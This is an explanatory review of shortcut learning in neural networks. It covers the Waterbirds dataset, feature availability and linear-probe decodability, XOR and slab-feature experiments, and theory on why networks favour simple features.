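# Feature availability and decodability as predictors of which shortcut a neural network learns

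## Shortcut features and the question of which one a network will use

Shortcut learning is a common failure in which a neural network relies on a property that predicts the right answer in its training data, then fails where that property no longer predicts it. For instance, an image classifier that recognises cows on grass may miss a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) introduced the term to bring together problems that researchers had discussed separately, under names such as "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect" (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture). Training data usually offer several properties that predict the answer, and a network tends to rely on one or a few of them. A line of research tries to predict which ones, mostly from how easily a network can extract each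 property.

### Waterbirds

The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for the purpose. The task is to say whether a picture shows a waterbird (a gull, a pelican, a mallard) or a landbird. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, ocean or lake for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set they put 95% of each kind of bird on the matching background and the other 5% on the wrong one. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water, and only 56 waterbirds on land. (These sizes also appear in Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, but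 against the wrong group names.)

In this literature, a feature is any property of the input that a network could use to predict the label. In Waterbirds, the bird is the core feature because it defines the label, and a rule based on it keeps working when the background changes. The background is a shortcut feature, which many papers call "spurious", because it predicts the label in the training data but nobody meant it to decide the label. People distinguish core from shortcut features using their knowledge of the task. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) define a spurious feature as one that predicts the label without being causally related to it. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that the field has no single formal definition. Calling a feature a shortcut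 always involves comparing it with another feature.

### How training leads to reliance on a feature

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in the pixels of an image and outputs a probability for each label. Training starts from random parameters, or from parameters learned on an earlier task (pretraining), and repeats one step many times. In each step, a loss function measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct labels on a batch of images. The training algorithm, called gradient descent, uses calculus to find which direction to move each parameter to lower that loss, then moves it slightly in that direction. Any change that brings the output closer to the correct label lowers the loss, whether it makes the network respond to a bird's beak or to waves in the image.

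Suppose the background is the easier of the two features to learn, so that early in training the output depends on it alone, and ignore that landbirds are more numerous. With cross-entropy, the usual loss function, each image pushes the output towards its own label with a force equal to the probability the network still gives the wrong label. That probability starts at about one half for every image, so the 4,555 images with matching backgrounds outweigh the 240 others nineteen to one, and reliance on the background grows. It stops growing once the network gives 95% probability to the label the background suggests. Each matching image then pushes with a force of 0.05 and each mismatched image with a force of 0.95, so the two groups balance, because 4,555 × 0.05 and 240 × 0.95 are both about 228.

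Only another feature, such as the bird, can lower the loss further. But by then the total push towards using the bird has fallen from about 2,400 (4,795 × 0.5) at the start to 456. The bird still influences the parameters, though much less than it would if the background had been uninformative.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved an extreme version of this for a small two-layer network. The label depended on whether two of the inputs differed, and a third input matched the label in nearly every example. As the number of inputs grew, accuracy tended to 100% on examples where the third input agreed with the label and to 0% where it disagreed. This happened with roughly as much data as would have been enough to learn the true rule if the third input had carried no information. The proof requires the disagreeing examples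 to become vanishingly rare. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share of these examples is fixed, as in Waterbirds, the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut.

### Tests in which the features disagree

Ordinary test images come from the same source as the training images, so 95% of them have matching backgrounds. A network that uses only the background scores 95% on these images but 0% on images where the bird and background don't match. A network that uses only the bird scores 100% on both. The general method is therefore to break the correlation at test time and check which feature predicts the network's answers.

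Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcut learning with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with every star in the top right or bottom left of the picture and every moon in one of the other two corners. The network did very well on similar new pictures, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved, because it had learned location. Other tests combine conflicting cues in a single object, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, which standard image classifiers tend to classify as an elephant.

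In the Waterbirds test set, half of each kind of bird appears on each background, so bird and background conflict in half the images. A classifier that used only the background would get 50% of the test images right. To estimate accuracy under ordinary conditions, Sagawa and colleagues weight each of the four groups' accuracy by that group's share of the training data, as *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) still does. Sagawa and colleagues also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups. The table compares their results for ResNet-50, a widely used image network that they started from pretrained parameters, with the two pure rules.

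| | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the background (arithmetic) | 95% | 0% |
| Reads only the bird (arithmetic) | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, trained until it fits every training image | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| ResNet-50, strong penalty on large parameters | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| ResNet-50, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |

The network stopped early relies almost entirely on the background. The one trained longest fits all 56 training images of waterbirds on land but still misclassifies 40% of new images from its worst group, so it probably memorised some of those 56. Average accuracy barely reflects either the reliance on background or the errors in the worst group.

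Worst-group accuracy is only a rough measure of reliance on the background, though. Waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images, so a network will tend to label uncertain cases "landbird" whatever the background. Unfamiliar backgrounds also lower accuracy by themselves. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on birds against plain grey, so that no background was associated with a label, and its worst-group accuracy on normal Waterbirds images was 75.2%. Their network trained on the usual data, where 95% of backgrounds match the label, scored almost the same, at 73.8%. A network trained with backgrounds assigned evenly reached 91.9%. Three species are also labelled as waterbirds when they should be landbirds, a known error that *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) found large enough to distort comparisons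 between test sets.

In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) swapped the background behind the same bird for one of a different type. They compared this with swaps between backgrounds of the same type, which show how much of the effect comes from the pasting. The type of background did shift the models' confidence. The models were from the CLIP family, which matches images to written descriptions, and had not been trained on Waterbirds. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), another CLIP model with no training on the task scored 75.3% on average and 47.2% on the worst group. A network can evidently rely on backgrounds before it is trained on a particular dataset.

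### Predictivity and availability

Suppose a network learns to classify birds from photos in which the background gives the right label 95% of the time and the bird gives it every time. The bird has higher predictivity, meaning it gives the right label more often, but not every network relies on it, so predictivity alone doesn't determine which feature a network uses. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls the other factor availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use a feature, regardless of how well the feature predicts the label.

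They trained a ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird matched the label in 99% of images and the background matched it at varying rates. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell on images where they conflicted, by far more than it would for a statistically optimal classifier. When they enlarged the bird, removed patches of scenery or took the colour out of the background, the background became harder to use but no less predictive, and accuracy on the conflicting images rose.

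The second experiment provides stronger evidence than the first. The first infers that the background was more available only because the network used it more than its predictivity warranted. Taken alone, that inference just gives the network's preference another name. Availability can predict which feature a network will use only if researchers measure or manipulate it without first looking at what the trained network chose.

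### Represented in the network, or relied on

One candidate measurement is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The researcher freezes the parameters of a network, runs images through it and records one layer's activations *h*, the list of numbers that the layer passes on. A single linear layer, softmax(*Wh* + *b*), then learns to predict a chosen property, such as the bird or the background, from *h*. Here *W* and *b* are the probe's own parameters, and softmax turns its scores into probabilities. The probe's accuracy on new images is the property's linear decodability at that layer. A linear layer can do little computation, so high accuracy means that the network has already put the information in a simple form. Even untrained networks do some of this. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found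 that a probe's error fell from 8% to 2% after the images had passed through layers with random parameters.

A probe may decode features that the network does not use, and miss features that it does. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the usual data, in which 95% of the backgrounds match the bird. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. For a network trained with no mismatched images, the same change raised it from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had the information about the bird, but the background overrode it. Izmailov and colleagues refitted only the last layer of a trained network, using a small set with all four groups equally common, and worst-group accuracy rose from 68.8% to 91.1%. The last layer is linear, so the refitted layer is in effect a probe for the bird. Much of the reliance on the background therefore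 came from how the original last layer weighted the two features. These networks had all been pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes many birds, which must have helped.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a network can also encode information that does not help with its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense about as well as from networks trained on sentences of mixed tense (82.8% against 82.9% for one design, where guessing gives 50%). Most of the information seems to have come from pretrained word representations. A feature's share of the variation in a network's activations also does not establish how much the feature matters. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation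 biases*, describe a network that computed an easy feature and a hard one equally reliably, although the easy one accounted for over half of the variation in the activations and the hard one for about 5%. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warns that probing alone does not show that a network depends on a feature. To show that, researchers have to change the feature and measure the effect on the network's answers.

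### Some use of the background is correct

Relying on the background is not necessarily a fault in a network. For example, a blurred photograph might come from a collection with equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, and show a bird against water. Judging by the bird alone, the chance that it is a landbird is 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. The water background favours "waterbird" by 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the label, together they favour "waterbird" by about 8 to 1. "Waterbird" is then the best answer, as long as backgrounds keep matching birds at the same rate. "Landbird" would be the better answer only if the bird alone made it more than 95% certain. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut beyond that of an optimal classifier.

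### Order, strength and switching point

In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues held that networks always learn the easiest solution, and that architecture (the design of the network), training data, loss function and optimiser (the rule for updating parameters) jointly determine which solution is easiest. How these factors do so was largely unknown. In *Shortcuts*, an article in The Gradient, three of the same researchers observed that location and shape both solved the star-and-moon problem and concluded that there was "no reason to expect the neural network to prefer one over the other". Yet their network relied on location rather than shape, and a footnote in the academic paper gives a reason: the network was fully connected, with separate parameters for every position in the picture. A convolutional network applies the same detectors everywhere, which would have kept it from taking that shortcut.

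Whether the choice of shortcut depends on the data or the model is easier to answer as three separate questions. One is whether different networks rank equally predictive features, such as a bird's plumage colour, its beak shape and the background, in the same order. If they do, a researcher could use the dataset to predict which feature a network will use, without knowing much about the network.

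Networks that rely mainly on the same feature may still differ in the strength of that reliance, meaning how consistently their answers follow the feature when it conflicts with others. The results of Sagawa and colleagues suggest that strength does not depend on the data alone, since the same architecture trained on the same images had a worst-group accuracy from 6.7% to 60.0%, depending on the training method.

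The remaining part is the switching point, the level at which a network begins to follow the bird instead as the predictivity of the background is lowered from 95%. A classifier given only two yes-or-no readings, one of the bird and one of the background, should follow whichever is more predictive, so it should switch where the two are equally predictive. A network for which the background is more available will keep following it below that level, and networks may differ in how far below. Waterbirds in its published form fixes the match between bird and background at 95%, so it cannot locate the switching point. Two networks that both follow the background at 95% might begin to differ at 90%, or not until 60%.

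## What can be read from a network before it is trained

To find a switching point, researchers need data in which they can set the predictivity of every feature. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made such data from artificial images and binary strings. They also ran linear probes on networks with random parameters, to test whether networks come to favour the features that are easiest to read before training. If so, researchers could predict a shortcut without training the network.

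### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen's main image set, Trifeature, shows single objects with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They drew every combination 100 times, tilting the object by up to 45 degrees and placing it at random, which gave 100,000 images. In a second set, the Navon letters, small copies of one letter form a large copy of another. The large letter counts as the shape and the small ones as the texture.

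In untrained versions of two convolutional networks, AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-50, probes on the upper layers decoded colour best of the three Trifeature properties, followed by shape and then texture. They decoded colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. On the Navon letters, where chance is 4%, probes identified both the large letter and the small one more than 60% of the time from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and about 25% of the time from ResNet-50. Accuracy also fell from each fully connected layer of AlexNet to the next, so a decodability score means little unless the layer is specified, although the order of the three Trifeature properties stayed the same.

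Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks to classify images by one feature while the others varied independently of the label. Training made the feature that determined the label more decodable, which they call enhancement, unless its decoding accuracy was already 100%. The irrelevant features became less decodable, which they call suppression, but remained decodable above chance.

In the central experiment, each of two features predicted the label perfectly on its own. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange. After training, colour was more decodable than shape when those two were paired, and shape was more decodable than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. Training can also make a network lose information about a feature that predicts the label perfectly. In AlexNet, shape became less decodable than it had been before training when it was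 paired with colour, as did texture when it was paired with shape.

How well a feature predicted the label made little difference to this loss. When one feature predicted the label perfectly and a second matched it only some of the time, training suppressed the second by about the same amount across most match rates. The second feature became slightly more decodable than before training only when it matched the label 90% of the time. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) describes a similar loss across the layers of trained networks, where the early layers encode the shortcut feature and the later ones progressively drop the core feature.

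The central experiment is a small test of forecasting. It contains only two comparisons, colour against shape and shape against texture, so a random ranking of the three features would get both right one time in six. ResNet-50 gave the same result as AlexNet, but it was tested on the same images.

Hermann and Lampinen also measured the outcome by probing, in a second round. They did not show these networks red trapezoids to see whether the answers followed colour or shape, so strictly the image experiments predict what a network represents rather than what it relies on. Later studies also found that these can differ. In vision transformers that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activations that influenced the answer although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes easily read the count from activations that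 had no influence on the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features that a true-or-false probe weighted most heavily in a language model with the features to which the model's behaviour was most sensitive. The two sets overlapped by about 12%.

### An easy feature against a more reliable one

The experiment with strings of 32 zeros and ones did measure reliance. The first 16 digits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other 16 carried a hard one, the XOR of two particular digits, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

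| First digit (*a*) | Second digit (*b*) | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A linear rule computes *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c* and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. To match XOR when exactly one digit is 1, it needs *w*₂ + *c* > 0 and *w*₁ + *c* > 0, which add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c* > 0. To match XOR when the digits are equal, it needs *c* ≤ 0 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *c* ≤ 0, which add up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c* ≤ 0. These two results contradict each other, so no choice of weights works. Neither digit helps on its own, because XOR is 1 half the time whatever that digit's value. A network needs an intermediate layer, for instance with one unit that detects "at least one of them is 1" and another that detects "both are 1", so that it can subtract the second from the first.

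Hermann and Lampinen fixed the XOR feature's predictivity at 90% and varied the easy feature's from 50% to 100%. They trained a five-layer fully connected network on 256 examples, then measured its reliance on each feature with test data in which the other feature no longer predicted the label. When the easy feature was a poor predictor, the network relied on XOR. But with the easy feature at 80%, the network already relied on it more than on XOR, although XOR was still the better predictor.

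An optimal classifier would instead follow the XOR feature when the two features disagree. The XOR feature favours its label by 9 to 1 and the easy feature favours the other by 4 to 1, so XOR should win by 9 to 4. The 256 training examples are also enough to identify the right pair of digits. A program that checked all 120 possible pairs among the 16 digits, which gradient descent does not do, would find the right one immediately. The XOR of the right pair matches the label in about 230 examples, while that of a wrong pair matches in about 128, give or take 8.

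Decodability in the untrained network again predicted which feature the network would come to rely on. Probes decoded the easy feature with about 75% accuracy and the XOR feature at chance. In a run where the easy feature had a predictivity of only 65%, the network still learned it first, then relied on it less as it learned XOR. In networks that had come to rely on the easy feature, even a nonlinear probe with 2,048 examples could recover little more of XOR than a linear one. Probes could still decode individual digits from the XOR half with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept some of the information needed to compute XOR but had not combined it.

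Theory gives a reason why the starting point should matter. In the network that LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed, a linear shortcut and an XOR rule both grow exponentially early in training, at similar rates, but the shortcut has a large head start, which grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs. The shortcut matches the label directly, so training pushes every hidden unit towards it from the first step. The push towards XOR depends on how strongly a unit already responds to the right combination of two inputs, and in a random network that response is tiny.

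*An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed* (2022) proves a more general theorem. To measure initial alignment, it squares the average product of the target and a unit's output, averages the result over random starting parameters, and takes the highest value among the units. If a yes-or-no function of binary inputs has negligible alignment with a fully connected network, noisy gradient descent cannot learn the function in a reasonable time. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) connects negligible alignment to functions whose value changes easily when a few inputs flip, such as the parity of a long string. The theorem can rule out features that a network could not learn in a reasonable time, but the XOR of two digits is learnable, and the theorem does not predict which of two learnable features a network will learn.

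### Similarity between runs

Hermann and Lampinen also asked whether networks trained separately on the same task end up with similar representations. They recorded each network's activations for many inputs, measured how much the activations differed between every pair of inputs, and correlated these differences between networks. The average correlation was 0.62 for pairs of networks trained on shape, 0.62 for untrained pairs, and 0.41 for pairs trained on texture, the hardest feature. In the experiment with strings, networks trained with a highly predictive easy feature resembled each other much more than networks that had to use XOR did.

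The XOR table suggests why, since two networks can both compute XOR perfectly and have negatively correlated representations. A network with units for "at least one digit is 1" and "both digits are 1" has identical activations for 01 and 10. Those two inputs produce different activations in a network with units for "only the first digit is 1" and "only the second digit is 1", which instead has identical activations for 00 and 11.

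Consistency across runs is a sign of an easy feature, but similar representations are poor evidence that two networks use the same feature. The representations of a network trained to report both the easy feature and XOR looked almost the same as those of a network trained on the easy feature alone. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) proved that networks made only of linear layers can have similar representations but compute different functions, or compute similar functions using different representations.

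### Two features learned equally well

In these experiments the features competed to predict one label. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, removed the competition by giving each feature its own output. This work is the source of the earlier example, in which a network's activations varied far more with an easy feature than with a hard one. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network predicted both perfectly on new data.

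Part of the gap came from the order of learning, since it narrowed but did not close when Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first. The rest came from the many ways of computing a hard feature, which spread its signal over different intermediate patterns. The gap disappeared when they counted all patterns of the four relevant inputs and also trained the hard feature first. Features present in 10% of the examples also took up less of the variation than equally difficult features present in half of them.

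The results for images were less orderly. Lampinen and colleagues trained two types of network to report colour, texture and shape, and both learned colour fastest and shape slowest. Plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, but residual networks, which have extra connections that carry signals past some layers, represented shape most strongly. When each picture contained three objects and the task involved comparing them, residual networks also represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. How easily or quickly a network learns a feature therefore does not determine how much of the network's activity that feature will occupy.

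Lampinen and colleagues took networks that had learned both an easy and a hard feature and trained new classifiers on their activations, using a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. Linear decodability could not have distinguished the two features, because the original networks' linear last layers had decoded both perfectly. Features can therefore differ in availability even when a linear probe decodes each of them perfectly.

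### What comes from the input

A probe on an untrained network may measure the data more than the network. In Trifeature, for example, a single pixel of the object reveals its colour. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) separated the contributions of the data and the network by running the same probes on the raw input, a random network and a trained one. The network was a transformer that read the digits of a number *n* in base 8 and wrote the next number in its Collatz sequence (*n*/2 if *n* is even, 3*n* + 1 if it is odd).

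| What the probe reads | Remainder of *n* divided by 16 | First digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw digits | 100% | 60.7% |
| Random network | 100% | 85.2% |
| Network after 2,000 training steps | 100% | 93.9% |
| Network after 160,000 training steps | 100% | 99.5% |

The remainder depends only on the last two digits, so it can be decoded from any representation that preserves them. The first digit of the answer depends on several digits together. It could be decoded much better from the random layers than from the raw input, and better still after training. Gomezjurado Gonzalez concludes that a probing study needs both the raw input and the untrained network as baselines before its results can count as evidence of learning.

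In other fields too, a probe's score may have little to do with training. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes for drug-likeness in a network that designs drug molecules scored 0.586 after training and 0.581 before it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports probe scores of 0.86 to 0.89 for untrained language models on tasks that involve comparing numbers. The probe had apparently learned a value for each number from the identity of its token (the unit of text the model reads), so the score was no evidence that the model represented the comparison. Training can make a larger difference. In *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), pretraining raised the scores for one property of geometric constraints by 0.17 to 0.22, but for another by only 0.04 to 0.05. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits a probe needs as well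 as how accurate it is. This method separates trained from random networks more clearly and is the basis for measuring extractability from pretrained models.

A signal that comes from the input may still help to forecast a shortcut. It would mean that the data largely determine which feature is easiest, so different architectures should tend to agree. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found some shared structure across 79 vision architectures with random parameters, though it differed strongly from what trained networks learn. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that networks with random parameters already lean towards simple functions, a bias that researchers had usually studied in trained networks, where the effects of the architecture and the optimiser are mixed. Hermann and Lampinen did not report probes on raw pixels, so their experiments cannot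 show how much AlexNet and ResNet-50 contributed to the order they found.

### Later tests

The order itself does not hold for all images. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, trained a small convolutional network and a small vision transformer on artificial pictures with four shapes and four textures. Shape defined the label, and texture usually matched it. On pictures where the two conflicted, the convolutional network followed texture 88% of the time and shape 6%. The transformer followed texture 94% of the time and shape 4%. In Trifeature, shape had beaten texture. (Classifiers trained on ImageNet are also known for following texture, although *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes this.)

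The reversal is evidence against a fixed ranking of shape over texture, but not against the idea that untrained decodability predicts which feature a network will learn. The textures in the new pictures may have been easier to decode. Park and colleagues did not report probes of the untrained networks on these pictures, so it is unknown whether probing would have predicted the reversal. In a separate experiment with textured digits, they trained linear classifiers on ten fixed representations, including raw pixels and the activations of two random networks. Where texture was a weak predictor, the classifiers did better on images where shape and texture conflicted if shape was more decodable. This result is nearly true by definition, because the decodability score and the classifier were both linear readouts of the same representation.

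The closest recent test of the general idea, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026), uses a different measurement, based on the neural tangent kernel. This kernel measures similarity between inputs and describes how a very wide network learns. In such a network, the random starting parameters determine the kernel before training begins. The kernel divides the training error into separate directions, each with a number λ. With squared-error loss, the error in a direction shrinks in proportion to *e*^(−ηλ*t*), where η is the learning rate and *t* is time, so the network learns directions with a large λ first. Lim and colleagues scored a feature's availability by how closely it lined up with these directions. In experiments with ResNet-18, shortcut features scored higher on availability than the true labels, even though they predicted the labels less well.

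The result fits Hermann and Lampinen's, but it is weaker evidence than a forecast would be. The datasets included Waterbirds and others that researchers use because networks take a known shortcut on them, so researchers already knew which of the compared features networks would favor. The score also mixes how common a feature is with how easy it is to extract, which the idea of availability is meant to separate. In Lim and colleagues' analysis of linear networks, a direction gets a large λ partly because many training examples share the feature. A shortcut that matches 95% of the labels could therefore score highly because it is common, even if it is no easier to extract.

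## Why networks prefer features that need only a simple decision rule

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple functions when more complex ones fit as well or better. To separate how easy a feature is from how common it is, they built datasets in which every feature is equally predictive and only the complexity of the rule linking it to the label varies. Researchers had mostly welcomed simplicity bias as a reason networks do well on new data. Shah and colleagues argued that it can also do harm, because a network may learn the simplest feature and ignore all the others.

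### Linear features and slab features

Shah and colleagues use artificial datasets in which each feature is a number between −1 and 1. For a linear feature, negative examples lie between −1 and −0.1 and positive ones between 0.1 and 1, so a single threshold at zero separates them. For a *k*-slab feature, positive and negative examples alternate across *k* regions, so a classifier needs a threshold in each gap between regions. They define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces a piecewise linear classifier needs to reach the best possible accuracy from that feature alone.

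| Feature | Labels from left to right (example) | Linear pieces needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | − + | 1 |
| 3-slab | + − + | 2 |
| 5-slab | − + − + − | 4 |
| 7-slab | + − + − + − + | 6 |

This definition is narrower than one based on the length of a feature's shortest description, but researchers can apply it without any network. The gaps between regions were 0.2 wide for every feature, so the linear feature did not have a wider gap than the slabs.

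A typical dataset had 50,000 examples and 50 features, of which one was linear and 49 were 5-slab. Each feature predicted the label perfectly on its own. Shah and colleagues then rotated the data at random, so that no network input corresponded to a single feature.

### The randomisation test

To measure reliance on a feature, they replaced its value in each test example with a random draw from the feature's overall distribution. This preserved the feature's usual range of values but removed its relation to the label. They then checked how well the network's scores still ranked positive examples above negative ones.

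They measured ranking by AUC, here the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of positive examples that score above a cut-off, and precision is the share of examples above the cut-off that are positive. The curve plots precision against recall as the cut-off moves. When the two classes are equally common, a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.0 and random scores have an AUC of about 0.5.

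If a network uses only the linear feature, randomising that feature should lower the AUC to 0.5, and randomising all the slabs should leave it at 1.0. The first result is more informative, because a network that relied mostly on the linear feature and slightly on the slabs could still score 1.0 with the slabs randomised, but would tend to score above 0.5 with the linear feature randomised.

### Sole reliance on the simplest feature

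Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and GRUs (a type of recurrent network, which reads its input in sequence) on the artificial data. They also trained four standard image networks, MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on a dataset they called MNIST-CIFAR. Each image has a handwritten digit from MNIST in the top half and a small photograph from CIFAR-10 in the bottom half. Images in one class show a zero above a car, and images in the other show a one above a truck.

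| Data | AUC after randomising the simplest feature | AUC after randomising all the others |
|---|---|---|
| One linear feature, 49 5-slabs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One 5-slab, 49 7-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR (digit as the simplest feature) | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

In every case the network relied almost entirely on the simplest feature. A fully connected network with 2,000 hidden units still did so when there were 249 slab features beside the linear one. The same networks were able to learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy on the same number of examples once the linear feature was removed.

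The comparison of 5-slabs with 7-slabs goes beyond Hermann and Lampinen's comparison of a linear feature with XOR. Neither kind of slab has any linear correlation with the label, so a linear probe on the raw input could predict little from either. The number of linear pieces still predicted which one the networks would use. Networks therefore seem to prefer simpler features even among nonlinear ones, not just linear features over all others.

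When all the features were 5-slabs, separately trained networks relied on different ones, depending on their random starting parameters. Simplicity therefore cannot predict which of several equally simple features a network will use.

Changing the training method made no difference on these datasets. Shah and colleagues tried three optimisers, four activation functions, dropout (which switches off random units during training) and starting parameters from a tenth to ten times the usual size. Starting from a network that already used 7-slabs did help. When they added a linear feature to the training data and continued training, the network began to use that feature but kept some of its reliance on the slabs. When they averaged the network's parameters equally with random ones before this further training, it ended up using only the linear feature.

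The MNIST-CIFAR result is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody counted the linear pieces that a digit or a photograph requires, so the claim that the digit is simpler rests on analogy with the artificial data. The digits are also more predictive in practice, since GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, compared with about 100% for the digits. When the two halves disagree, a classifier that is 95% accurate on photographs should therefore predict the digit's class. It is striking that the networks ignored the photographs completely, but a network could follow the digit without having a shortcut bias.

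### A less reliable feature that still wins

Another experiment does show shortcut bias. Shah and colleagues lowered the linear feature's predictivity to 95% by giving it random values between −0.1 and 0.1 in 10% of the examples, a range in which it doesn't predict the label. The other 49 features were 7-slabs that predicted the label perfectly. An optimal classifier would follow the slabs whenever they disagreed with the linear feature.

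Shah and colleagues tested six fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units. For each network, they tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, with up to 10 million updates, and kept the best. The networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples. Randomising the linear feature reduced their accuracy to about 50%, so they were making almost no use of the slabs. Without the linear feature, the same networks reached about 100%.

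The networks' accuracy on their own training data was higher, at 98.4% to 99.9%. The linear feature points to the wrong label in about 2,000 of the 40,000 training examples, so the networks must have memorised most of these. These examples penalised reliance on the linear feature alone, as images with mismatched backgrounds penalise reliance on the background in Waterbirds, but the networks reduced the penalty by memorising individual examples.

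The XOR feature that Hermann and Lampinen's networks neglected was only 90% predictive, whereas the slabs here were 100% predictive. In a further test, Shah and colleagues lowered the linear feature's predictivity to 75%, and the networks still relied on it. Averaging the predictions of up to ten networks did not help, because they all made the same mistakes. This would put the switching point below 75%, but the training set was small enough for the networks to overfit, which may have made the slabs harder to learn.

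### Why the linear weight grows first

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a simplified dataset. Each example has a label *y* of 1 or −1 and *d* inputs. The first input is linear and equals *y*. The second is a 3-slab feature, which is 0 for negative examples and either 1 or −1, with equal chance, for positive ones. The rest are random noise. The network has one hidden layer of *k* units:

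*f*(*x*) = Σⱼ *v*ⱼ ReLU(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ)

ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each output weight *v*ⱼ stays fixed at 1/√*k* or −1/√*k*, and training changes only the weights *w*ᵢⱼ. These start as small random numbers with variance 1/(*dk* log⁴*d*). The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *y f*(*x*)), which is zero when an example's score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. The theorem assumes that *d* is large compared with √*k* log *k* and that the training set has at least on the order of *d*² examples.

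Under these conditions, Theorem 1 states that after a limited number of steps the network classifies new examples almost perfectly, and that with high probability its weights satisfy

|*w*₁ⱼ| ≈ 2/√*k* (linear input)

|*w*₂ⱼ| = O(1/(√(*dk*) log *d*)) (slab input)

where O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". The linear weight ends up larger by a factor of at least about √*d*, and the slab weight hardly moves from its random starting value.

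This preference comes from how the training examples change each weight. When a hidden unit is active on an example, gradient descent changes its weight on input *i* in proportion to *v*ⱼ*yx*ᵢ. For the linear input, *yx*₁ is always 1, so every such example moves the weight in the same direction. The unit is active on about half of the examples, so a step of size η adds about η*v*ⱼ/2 to the weight.

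For the slab input, *yx*₂ is 0 on negative examples, 1 on half of the positive ones and −1 on the other half. The contributions to the slab weight's gradient therefore cancel unless the unit is active more often on one side of the slab than on the other. Only the slab weight can create that imbalance, and it starts very small. LaBonte and Muthukumar found that a linear shortcut has a similar early advantage over XOR.

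After *t* steps, the linear weight is about *t*η*v*ⱼ/2, and each example's score *y f*(*x*) is about *t*η/4. After about 4/η steps, the score approaches 1 and the hinge loss approaches zero, which removes the training signal for learning anything else.

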